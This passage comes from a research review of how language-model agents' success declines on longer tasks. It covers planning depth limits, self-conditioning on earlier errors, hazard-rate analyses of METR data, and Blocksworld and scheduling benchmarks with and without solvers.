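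A transformer is the kind of neural network behind language models. GPT-4o could plan only two more steps than a tiny network. GPT-5.4's seven steps may be an underestimate, because OpenAI doesn't offer extra training for that model and the researchers could only give it examples.

After extra training, Qwen 2.5 7B perfectly solved stars with ten branches of three points, which have 31 points in total. No model given extra training could solve stars with two branches of six points, which have only 13. Song and Cai's account centres on how much the model must keep track of, but here the number of steps in the chain mattered more than the amount of information.

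Models went from perfect answers to guessing when the depth rose by one. But Xu and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model for each depth in these comparisons, so the sudden drop is in what models can learn through training. Copies trained on the greatest depth they could learn could also handle somewhat deeper stars, up to eight steps for the best models, and their performance declined more gradually. Training directly on six, seven or eight steps never got a model above guessing.

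The likely reason is that training rewarded only a correct final answer. A model that worked out five of six steps got no more credit than one that worked out none, so training did not reinforce partial progress. Xu and colleagues note that earlier research got small transformers past 15 steps by mixing easy and hard examples. When they trained models to write the route backwards from the target, the models solved 20-step stars after only 20 training updates.

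The ceiling thus applies to planning that a model has to discover by itself and carry out silently. It doesn't limit an agent that reasons in writing. The ceiling may help overseers, because a model that can't make a long plan silently has to write it where someone can read it. Xu and colleagues make this argument but acknowledge that they tested only star-shaped networks, which have no shortcuts. Real tasks often contain clues that let a model get further without tracing every step.

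### Is lost information a common cause of failure?

Puzzles can isolate a cause but can't show how often it matters in practice. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, two models from 2025, attempted tasks on websites, on a computer's command line, in databases and with simulated robot arms. Combining subtasks made some tasks longer. The models failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs overall.

Success rates fell quickly as tasks got longer. On robot tasks of four increasing lengths, GPT-5 mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. For the web and command-line tasks, the starting set contained only tasks GPT-5 mini had already solved in a trial run. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so the first drop on these tasks may be exaggerated.

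An AI judge sorted the failures by cause. On a sample of 40 runs, its labels agreed closely with a human expert's, somewhat more closely than two human experts agreed with each other. Planning errors, such as missing or badly ordered steps, accounted for 65% of GPT-5 mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Three categories best fit the fourth view: running out of memory, neglecting an earlier instruction, and acting on a false assumption. Together they made up 21% of GPT-5 mini's failures but only 7% of Claude's. Claude more often failed because it missed or mishandled a change in its surroundings, which caused about a third of its failures.

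On these figures, losing track explains a minority of failures and its share varies a lot between models, but the categories overlap. In one robot task, the agent reached for a second cube while its gripper still held the first. This could equally be a planning error, because the plan lacked a step to put the first cube down, or a tracking error, because the agent acted as if its gripper were empty. An agent that misses a change in its surroundings also has a false picture of the world.

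The counts are broken down by kind of work and by model, but not by task length, so they can't show whether lost information causes a growing share of failures as tasks get longer, as the fourth view would predict. To find out, researchers would need to log the true state after every action on ordinary work, at several task lengths, and compare it with what the agent believed at the time.

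## Does the chance of error rise during a run?

In the second view, the chance of error at each step stays the same throughout a run, so results on short jobs can be used to predict results on long ones. In the fourth, that chance rises as the model loses track, which makes success drop earlier and more steeply than results on short jobs suggest.

Consider an agent whose chance of error is 0.01% at the first step and grows by 0.01 percentage points with every step, so that it reaches 1% at step 100. An overseer who has seen only 20-step jobs would forecast far too much success on longer ones:

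| Steps | Forecast, assuming a constant rate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 98% |
| 50 | 95% | 88% |
| 100 | 90% | 60% |
| 200 | 81% | 13% |

In controlled tests, some models get worse as a task gets longer, though often because the later steps are harder or an early mistake carries forward. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle whether the chance of error rises during ordinary work.

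### Planting errors in a model's history

In the running-sum task from the first section, Sinha and colleagues asked the model only to look up numbers and add them, so it had nothing to plan. They released the study in September 2025 and presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 1% error rate, 86% of its runs would have passed turn 15 without a mistake, but fewer than half did. This gap does not by itself show that the error rate rises during a run, because the first turn is easier than the others. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires only a lookup, while every later turn also requires an addition.

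A second measure gives better evidence because it counts each mistake only once. Sinha and colleagues also marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy on this measure still fell as runs went on.

The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the history or from the errors in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history was completely correct, so length did some harm. It was lower still when more of the planted answers were wrong, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

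Larger models were much more accurate over long runs, but they were still affected by earlier errors. With a correct history, three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100. All three got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a list of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

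Self-conditioning starts only after a mistake, so, like other clustered errors, it can't make the success curve steeper under all-or-nothing scoring. It matters in jobs that can still succeed after a mistake, because it can cause many more mistakes to follow the first.

The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up values or only added two numbers. When they received the numbers directly and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined. That supports the fourth view, since the total is the part of the task the model has to track.

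### Reasoning models escaped the effect

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. First, reasoning models learn partly from rewards for getting tasks right, which may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. Second, the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history, and the models did not refer back to their previous answers when working out the next one.

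Other remedies worked less well. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their performance then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing from this and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long list of words at once and looked for the longest list they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

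| Model (all from 2025) | Longest list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 words |
| Grok 4 | 384 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 words |

If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it was about 1 in 10,000 per word. But the test can't show whether it was constant, because it reports only one length per model. A sum is also an unusually forgiving long task, because a model can add the numbers in any order and in separate groups.

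It is less clear how far agents doing realistic work escape self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs annotated by other researchers, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. An agent that repeats a failed search may be imitating its earlier actions, or it may be unable to come up with a better one. Researchers can separate these explanations by planting errors, but not by reading the record afterwards.

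### When the mistake is also in the world

In the running-sum task, a mistake exists only in the history, so correcting the old answer removes it completely. An agent that works with files or databases leaves its mistakes there too, and editing the record of its actions doesn't undo them.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused other agents' runs on simulated planning tasks at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value, then had one of the two models take over. They measured how many of the next two or three unfinished entries that model got right.

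| What the history contained | Entries right |
|---|---|
| The original record of the mistake | 50% |
| A false record that the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |
| The original record and an uninformative note | 51% |
| The original record and a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 66% |

Although the false record contained the right answer, the models did worse with it than with the unedited history, possibly because they treated the entry as finished. A cap of 24 steps may also explain part of the difference, since more runs reached it with the false record (80%) than with the helpful note (60%). The models inherited another model's mistakes, so this isn't a direct test of self-conditioning. But it shows that a history with no visible errors, which helped in the running-sum task, can hurt an agent whose surroundings still contain the error.

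Mistakes that persist can also make an agent look as if it is getting worse when it isn't. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B number a series of records, then changed one of its answers to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. Every later answer was wrong, even though the model correctly added one each time. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, the model returned to the right number within two steps.

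The same thing happens in longer, less artificial work. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data-analysis sessions, errors specific to long sessions made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's. In the largest group of these errors, the model's work on that turn was right but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn. The rate of wrong answers could therefore rise throughout a session while the rate of new mistakes stayed level.

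### Repeating the same operation

A more direct test keeps the operation the same and changes only how often the model has to perform it. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, with tasks such as replacing letters in a string and adding integers. If the error rate were constant, doubling the number of operations would square the success rate. In their tests, the success rate fell faster than that and collapsed around a particular length. For every model and task, they rejected the hypothesis that errors occur independently at each step.

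This is strong evidence against extrapolating from short tasks at a constant error rate, but weaker evidence that the rate rises *during* a run. Each letter in a string of 200 might be harder to handle than in a string of 20, even the first, perhaps because the model has more similar items to confuse. Success would then fall faster than a constant rate predicts, even if the model was no more likely to make an error at the end of the long string than at the beginning.

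Serval measured errors step by step, which avoids this problem. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records in each of 20 runs. For each record, it had to update the count, copy a code and add two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. With no outside interference, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step, with no clear rise.

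For recognising duplicates, however, the chance of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1% in the next 200. Seven of the 20 runs had such an error in the first 200 steps, and 12 of the remaining 13 had one in the next 200. At a constant rate, about eight runs would have reached the end without one, but only one did. Repeating the experiment on a second machine gave almost the same figures.

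The later steps were also harder. A code could reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in a run, and the model often missed these distant repeats. Late in a run, the model also had more old codes to confuse with new ones, and it wrongly reported a new code as a duplicate once before step 200 and 39 times after. When a code reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model was no more likely to miss it late in the run than early.

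Self-conditioning probably wasn't the main cause. When Serval looked only at runs with no earlier error of any kind, the chance of a duplicate error still rose after step 200, though this rests on five late errors on each machine. The pattern matters more to an overseer than its cause. If a job depends more and more on things the agent saw long ago, the chance of error at each step can rise even though the agent handles each new item as well as before.

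### A constant rate as a rough fit

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), the largest of these controlled studies, at first seems to support a constant error rate. It analysed 10,664 runs by nine models, mostly from 2024, on four artificial tasks: keeping account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links by inspecting one link at a time. For each of the 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared how well a constant-rate curve, a straight line and a sudden threshold fitted the results. The constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 combinations, and the threshold fitted best in the other eight.

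A curve can be the best of three without being accurate, especially when it has at most five lengths to fit. Results on the hidden-chain task fell much faster than a constant rate allows for some models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
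| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

By the squaring rule, Qwen2.5's 87% at 8 steps should fall to about 76% at 16. The percentages could come from as few as 15 runs per setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance, but GPT-4o mini's fall from 100% to 20% is very unlikely to be.

Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. This doesn't follow if agents rarely recover from a mistake, and Mittal reports that they rarely do. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers. Over many 30-step runs, its accuracy will average about 90% on the first ten steps and 60% on the last ten, because more runs have gone wrong by then. A test for a rising hazard should count, at each step, only the runs that are still correct.

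In another comparison, Mittal shortened the history the agents could see. Each doubling of task length reduced the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by about 50% with the shortened one. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in the running-sum task, where keeping only the most recent turns helped.

The results probably differ because the agents lost information they needed. In a running sum, the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns, so dropping the rest removes old errors without losing anything useful. Mittal suggests that the shortened histories deprived agents of their own earlier reasoning. This is a good reason to check what an agent still needs before cutting its history. But the result only weakly supports Mittal's broader claim that the number of steps causes the decline and context length doesn't, because shortening the histories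 also removed useful information.

The study's projected success rates at the lengths of well-known benchmarks are best ignored because they don't follow from its own average of 61% reliability per step. That average would give about 2% success over eight steps, not the reported 42%.

### What METR's data seem to show

For ordinary work, the argument has turned on METR's data. Ord gave up the constant hazard of the half-life hypothesis after Gus Hamilton refitted those data with a *Weibull curve*, a standard tool of survival analysis:

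P(success on a task of length *t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

Here *s* sets the overall scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model. Ord puts the typical value at about 0.6 for AI agents and at 0.37 for humans, which would mean that the hazard falls faster for humans.

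For an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, the change has large effects in both directions:

| Task length | Constant hazard (*k* = 1) | Falling hazard (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard makes the agent more likely to succeed on long tasks but shortens the tasks it can do with high reliability. It would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard. Ord stresses how uncertain such figures are. The type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer.

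### Why easy and hard tasks can imitate a falling hazard

Zhao argues that this evidence can't show what happens during a task, because the points on the curve come from different tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a constant 10% chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success overall | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
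|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

Across all tasks combined, the agent's chance of error appears to fall as a run continues, even though it does not fall on any individual task. As in the first section's example of mixed tasks, the runs that have not yet failed are mostly on easy tasks, so the apparent hazard moves towards the 10% for those tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original half-life paper.

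The overall hourly failure rate among runs still going can fall even if the chance of failure rises on every task. If that chance rose in equal steps over four hours, from 5% to 14% on easy tasks and from 50% to 80% on hard ones, the overall rate would still fall from 28% to 19%.

Zhao's proof, mentioned in the first section, makes this general. METR's curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

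where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls. Suppose that every task has a Weibull hazard with the same *k*, and that tasks differ only in how large the hazard is. Some mixture of easy and hard tasks will then produce METR's curve exactly if *k* is at least *β*, and no mixture will if *k* is smaller. A curve with *β* = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.9), a constant one (*k* = 1) or a rising one (*k* = 2). More data of the same kind would not help, because even a perfectly measured curve sets only a lower limit on *k*.

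The same problem affects comparisons of newer models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds, Claude Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five steps, while GPT-6 Astra's declined more gradually on the same group of tasks. The scores for longer and shorter runs come from different tasks, so they can't show whether either model's chance of error at each step changed as it worked.

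### What repeated runs add

Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. In the example above, if the agent attempts every one-hour task twice, it succeeds both times on 81% of the easy tasks and 25% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. It has the same success rate on a single run of the two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mixture of tasks.

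If the hazard rises during a task, two one-hour runs are safer than one two-hour run because neither reaches the more dangerous second hour. If it falls, the two shorter runs are riskier because both have to get through the more dangerous first hour. Zhao therefore asks how many times as long a task must be for one run to succeed as often as two runs of the original task both succeed. The answer is two if the hazard is constant, less than two if it rises, and more than two if it falls.

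Zhao applied this test to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95% interval was entirely above two in any of the main analyses, so Zhao found no clear sign of a falling hazard. In the older release, the five models with the longest time horizons, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had estimated ratios between about 1.2 and 1.35. Their intervals were all entirely below two, which points to a rising hazard.

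Results from the newer release are less consistent. Of the ten models with long horizons, five had enough data for the most careful version of the test, and three of those had intervals below two. When Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten models had an interval below two.

The test depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

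- Repeated runs must be independent once the task is fixed. If a server fault spoils several runs at once, they agree too often, which imitates a rising hazard. Zhao's most careful version compares only runs from different batches, but a fault that lasts across batches could still mislead it.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and the choice of which tasks to repeat must not distort it.
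- METR's S-shaped curve must describe the overall success rates well.
- A one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer task.

The last assumption is the hardest to accept. Suppose an agent can always do some tasks and never do others. Two runs on the same task then both succeed as often as one does, so the ratio is one, which would normally be the most extreme sign of a rising hazard. But this agent never gets worse during a run. Its success rate falls on longer tasks because they are more likely to require something it can't do. Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven guide to its difficulty for AI, which makes this kind of explanation more plausible.

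Zhao accepts that the results fit either explanation. The results undermine the claim that METR's data show a falling hazard, but they don't establish that agents get worse as they work.

### The experiment that would settle it

Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths, with each shorter version taken from the beginning of the longest. Zhao would repeat each version many times and plant errors in some runs. A four-hour software job would be suitable if a program could check the result after each hour. Researchers could count how many of the runs that were still correct after the first hour went wrong in the second, then do the same for the third and fourth hours.

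To show whether the chance of error rises during a run, studies would need to date each failure by when the mistake was made, not when it became visible. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the original fault typically occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap before its visible symptom was another 67% of the run. Dating failures by their symptoms would therefore make errors seem to happen late. Wang and colleagues' dates for the faults may make errors seem to happen early, because they looked for the earliest fault in each run. If a run contains several faults, the first will usually come early even if the chance of error is constant.

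If more runs failed in the third hour, the work in that hour might simply be harder. To check, a second group of agents could start at the third hour with correct files and an accurate summary of the earlier work. If this group failed just as often, harder work would explain the rise, but if it failed less often, something about the earlier hours must have been harming the original agents. A third group could start with the same correct files but a history full of mistakes that had since been fixed, which would show whether past errors do harm even after they are corrected.

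The main obstacle to answering this is the number of runs needed. Reliably distinguishing a 5% chance of failure in one hour from a 10% chance in another takes roughly 430 runs that are still correct at the start of each hour.

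## Do stronger models, solvers and tools remove the drop or move it?

Most of the tests so far made a task longer without changing the model's job. Changing the model or its job can reveal more about why plans fail. Stronger models have moved the drop in Blocksworld a long way, and for most models a solver moves the drop in scheduling further still. Feedback after every move didn't help in Tower of Hanoi.

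### Blocksworld across model generations

PlanBench's Blocksworld test has 600 problems, each with only three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). GPT-4-era models did poorly even on small problems. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), standard language models consistently failed on problems with more than a few blocks, even when prompted to reason step by step.

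OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, solved 587 of the 600 PlanBench problems, or 98%. *A Fully Differentiable Neuro-Soft-Symbolic Framework for Perceptual Task Planning* (2026), which quotes that result, reports that each problem took about 40 seconds and cost about 42 cents. Because o1-preview solved nearly all the problems, PlanBench can't show where the model's success rate drops.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much larger problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. PlanBench's Blocksworld plans need at most 16 steps, while their problems have up to 477 blocks and plans that can exceed 1,000 steps. They wrote 45 new problems for each of eight kinds of planning, gave each model one attempt without tools, and used a program to check every plan. For comparison, they gave conventional solvers 30 minutes per problem. A later version of the study adds Gemini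 3.1 Pro.

| Planner | Blocksworld problems solved, of 45 | Same problems with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Best of three solvers | 29 | 29 |

Across all eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360, the best solver 234, and GPT-5 205. The solvers typically needed only seconds on one processor core, while the language models used far more computing power.

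Even the best models failed on about a quarter of the Blocksworld problems. The published results are totals across all problem sizes, so they don't show at what size each model's success rate drops or how steeply.

The Gemini models' written reasoning shows that in Blocksworld they often used Gupta and Nau's simple method of moving every block to the table first, which needs almost no search. When a model uses this method and still fails, the cause could be a slip in a long list of moves or losing track of where the blocks are, but it can't be the difficulty of the problem.

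Some of the valid plans were very long, including a 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for an elevator problem. A model that got 99.9% of steps right would complete a plan that long correctly only 18% of the time. GPT-5's success is consistent with its long runs in the running-sum task, though one plan isn't enough to establish an error rate.

The scrambled names test the third view. Replacing every name with a random string does not change the plan's length, the search it requires, or the solvers' results. But GPT-5's total fell from 205 to 152, and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Those losses must come from how the models handle the description.

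Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 14 problems, and recognising problems from its training doesn't seem to be the reason it lost so few. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of planning problem despite the scrambling, which may have helped it there. But it lost 7 of the 104 problems in those four kinds and 7 of the 141 in the four it never recognised.

Other models of the same period failed much sooner. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on problems with 5 to 100 blocks. By 30 blocks, each model solved at most 20% of the problems when it had to write the plan itself.

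The two studies used different models and prompts. Flash models are faster and cheaper than their makers' strongest models. Jiang and colleagues described the problems in English, while Corrêa and colleagues used formal notation and added two solved examples and a checklist of common mistakes. Nobody has tested which difference matters most, so a statement such as "models fail at 30 blocks" means little unless it specifies the model and the form of the prompt.

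### "Reasoning collapse" in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report what they call reasoning collapse across nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. They divided each puzzle into five or six difficulty levels and tested six reasoning models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. Newer models had overtaken all six by late 2026, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already more than a year old when the study appeared in April.

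On average, success fell most between levels 3 and 4, but the position of the drop varied widely. On satisfiability problems, most models failed from level 3, while GPT-5 Pro passed every level up to 6. In a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, all six models passed level 3, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and none passed level 5. DeepSeek V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, yet it failed early on other puzzles. Most models failed Sudoku at level 1, so there was hardly any drop.

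These results are good evidence that stronger models fail later, and that a model's limit on one puzzle poorly predicts its limit on another. They are weaker evidence that the drops are sharp. Utsho and colleagues define the collapse threshold as the level at which success falls fastest, but every declining curve has such a point, even the curve of a model with a constant error rate. The levels are also categories the researchers chose, so difficulty may rise much more from level 3 to level 4 than from level 2 to level 3.

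The paper's main hypothesis is that a model that follows an algorithm should decline gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. The paper's formula for Tower of Hanoi contradicts this, because it assumes a constant error rate per move, which produces a steep fall even in a model that follows the right algorithm. So we can't tell from an abrupt drop which kind of reasoning a model uses.

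### Letting a solver do the work

To use a solver, a language model has to translate the problem into notation the solver can read, most commonly PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). For the puzzle in the first section, it would list the four blocks, the starting facts (red is on blue, yellow is on orange, and so on) and the goal (orange is on red). The solver, rather than the model, then works out the moves.

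In 2024, translation was often better than direct planning, but not always. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that stronger models such as GPT-4o could do both, while even the largest Llama 3.1 model could do neither.

In the study by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash correctly translated every Blocksworld problem into PDDL, up to 100 blocks. The solver often failed to produce a plan for large problems because it ran out of time or crashed, so the researchers scored translations by whether they matched a reference file. The task was close to copying, because each statement in the description corresponded to one line of PDDL. The result shows that the model could reproduce a long list of facts without a mistake. Copying needs no search and no tracking of changes, so the contrast with direct planning fits the second, third and fourth views about equally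 well.

A scheduling experiment separates them better. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday tasks, such as cooking a meal, and asked for the schedule that finishes soonest. Each action takes a certain time, some actions must wait for others, and the rest can run at once. There were 50 problems at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 100 actions. In the solver condition, the model listed the actions, durations and dependencies for CP-SAT, a solver designed for such problems.

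| Model | Direct, 5 actions | 15 | 30 | 50 | 100 | With solver, 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 22% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 94% | 60% | 8% | 0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 96% | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 98% | 98% | 90% | 68% | 20% | 100% |
| Average | 96% | 77% | 40% | 19% | 5% | 83% |

The averages hide large differences between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 94% to 6% when the number of actions doubled from 15 to 30. A constant error rate per action would have left it at 88%, and a constant error rate per dependency would have left it at about 86%, since larger problems also have more dependencies per action. This drop is therefore sharp in the stricter sense, while Qwen3.6's decline is much more gradual. With the solver, three models stayed at 94% or above, and only GPT-5-mini fell far.

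The third view can't explain these failures, because the problems need no search. Any number of actions can run at once, so each one should start as soon as all the actions it depends on have finished. A short program can work this out in a single pass, so the solver helps here by keeping track of dependencies and times reliably.

Gemini 3 Flash made a typical bookkeeping mistake in a breakfast task. The eggs can go into the pan only when the buttered pan is ready, after 310 seconds, and the eggs are whisked, after 360 seconds. The model listed every dependency correctly but counted from 310 seconds, so its total was 50 seconds too short. Averaged over all models and sizes, roughly a fifth of direct answers had the dependencies right and the total time wrong.

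Nearly two-fifths of direct answers were wrong in every respect. Zhang and colleagues think the models failed to produce a complete, readable plan in these cases. The length of the final answer, the issue raised under the first view, is unlikely to be the main cause, because a translation also has to list every action, duration and dependency, and most models managed that at 100 actions. The translators did have an advantage, though, because they could rewrite a faulty file up to three times.

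A second set of problems, in a simulated kitchen, adds limits such as how much each station can hold, and its results offer some support for the third view. Direct planning succeeded on 54% of problems in which certain steps had to finish at matching times, but on only 4% of those that required choosing what to make before a deadline. The problems were similar in size, averaging eight items in the first group and seven in the second, so the kind of constraint mattered more than the size. The solver succeeded on every problem in both groups.

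### Errors in the translation

A solver's guarantee covers only the description it was given. If that description is wrong, the solver can return a valid plan for a different problem, and a program that checks the plan against the same description won't detect the error.

The choice of notation had a large effect on such errors. When the same four models translated the scheduling problems into a version of PDDL that handles time, average accuracy was 13% at 5 actions and 0% at 80 or more. Writing "step 2 comes before step 4" takes one line in CP-SAT's format, but in PDDL the model has to define a fact such as "step 2 is done", make step 2 produce it, make step 4 require it, and include the completion of every step in the goal. If any of these is missing, the solver may leave out part of the task.

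Zhang and colleagues tested whether the PDDL notation caused the low accuracy by having the models write a plain list of actions, durations and dependencies, which ordinary software converted into PDDL. Accuracy rose from almost zero to well over half. The models had understood the tasks but couldn't express them consistently in PDDL.

With PDDL, the total time was right for 45% of the problems, but the plan was right for only 5%. An overseer who checked only the total time would have accepted many schedules with missing steps or dependencies. Comparing the list of goals and dependencies with the original request would catch more of these errors.

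Some of the errors are debatable. In one cake recipe, GPT-5-mini's PDDL file required a hot oven and greased pans before baking, which made the schedule 62 minutes long instead of 53. The test counts this as a mistake because the instructions never stated those two requirements, though a cook would probably agree with them. An agent that adds unstated requirements should list them for the overseer, because they may be wrong.

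Translations can also fail simply because they are long. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly translated over 70% of Blocksworld problems with up to 80 blocks, but only 30% of those with 100. Its faulty files often contained starting facts that weren't in the description, or left out goals. When Jiang and colleagues gave it one sentence at a time, its accuracy at 100 blocks rose to 100%. The individual lines were no harder in the long files, so the amount of text must have caused the errors.

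They then tested large problems with short descriptions, such as "all even-numbered blocks are in one stack". A model that translates such a sentence directly has to write out hundreds of facts, and accuracy often fell steeply on larger problems. When the models instead wrote a short program to generate the facts, the best ones made no errors at any size in the main tests. The same approach worked in Lawsen's Tower of Hanoi test, where models wrote a program to print the moves.

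Having a model translate the problem for a solver works less well when the problem changes partway through. In the kitchen problems, this approach succeeded 99% of the time when nothing changed. When new orders or equipment failures interrupted the work and the model had to rewrite the whole description after each event, success fell to 46%, compared with 24% for direct planning.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the procedure so that the model described only what the event had changed. Software kept finished actions and the start times of running actions unchanged, and the solver rescheduled the rest. Success rose to 85%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose from 4% to 84%. The procedure is close to the external record that Song and Cai propose, and its results support the fourth view's advice to keep the state outside the model. They are less clear evidence that the models had lost track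 of the state, because many of the original failures were badly formatted files. An agent that replans should edit a stored description instead of writing a new one.

### Feedback after every move

Feedback that gave the planner the true state, but did none of the planning, didn't prevent the drop in the move-by-move Tower of Hanoi test by Su and colleagues. The models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, could also see all their earlier moves. With 8 disks, when a model returned to a position, it repeated its earlier move about 40% of the time, even though the history showed that this move had led back to the same position.

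Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who picks legal moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices differed more from both, which the researchers take as a sign that the models were following fixed patterns. The difference from the perfect player is informative, but the difference from the random player may be partly an artefact. Larger puzzles have more positions, so a model may visit many of them only once, and a single choice can't show an even spread over three moves, even if the model chose at random.

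The models failed even with feedback, which counts against the simplest form of the fourth view, that a correct record of the state would be enough. Apple's test, which supplied the method, suggests that the method alone isn't enough either. Models of that period therefore probably needed both, and Meyerson and colleagues' model had both.

Feedback looks more useful in *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests 12 models on planning with software tools. In one part, the model writes a complete plan before acting. In another, it sees a record of the actions and results so far and chooses the next one to three actions. An AI judge scores the answers.

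| Model | Complete plan correct | Next actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 77% |

All 12 models did better with the record, and the gap was smaller for the stronger ones. But the record came from a prepared example, so the models never had to continue from their own mistakes, unlike in Tower of Hanoi. The scores are also averages over many kinds of task. They show that complete plans are harder, but not that success drops sharply at some length.

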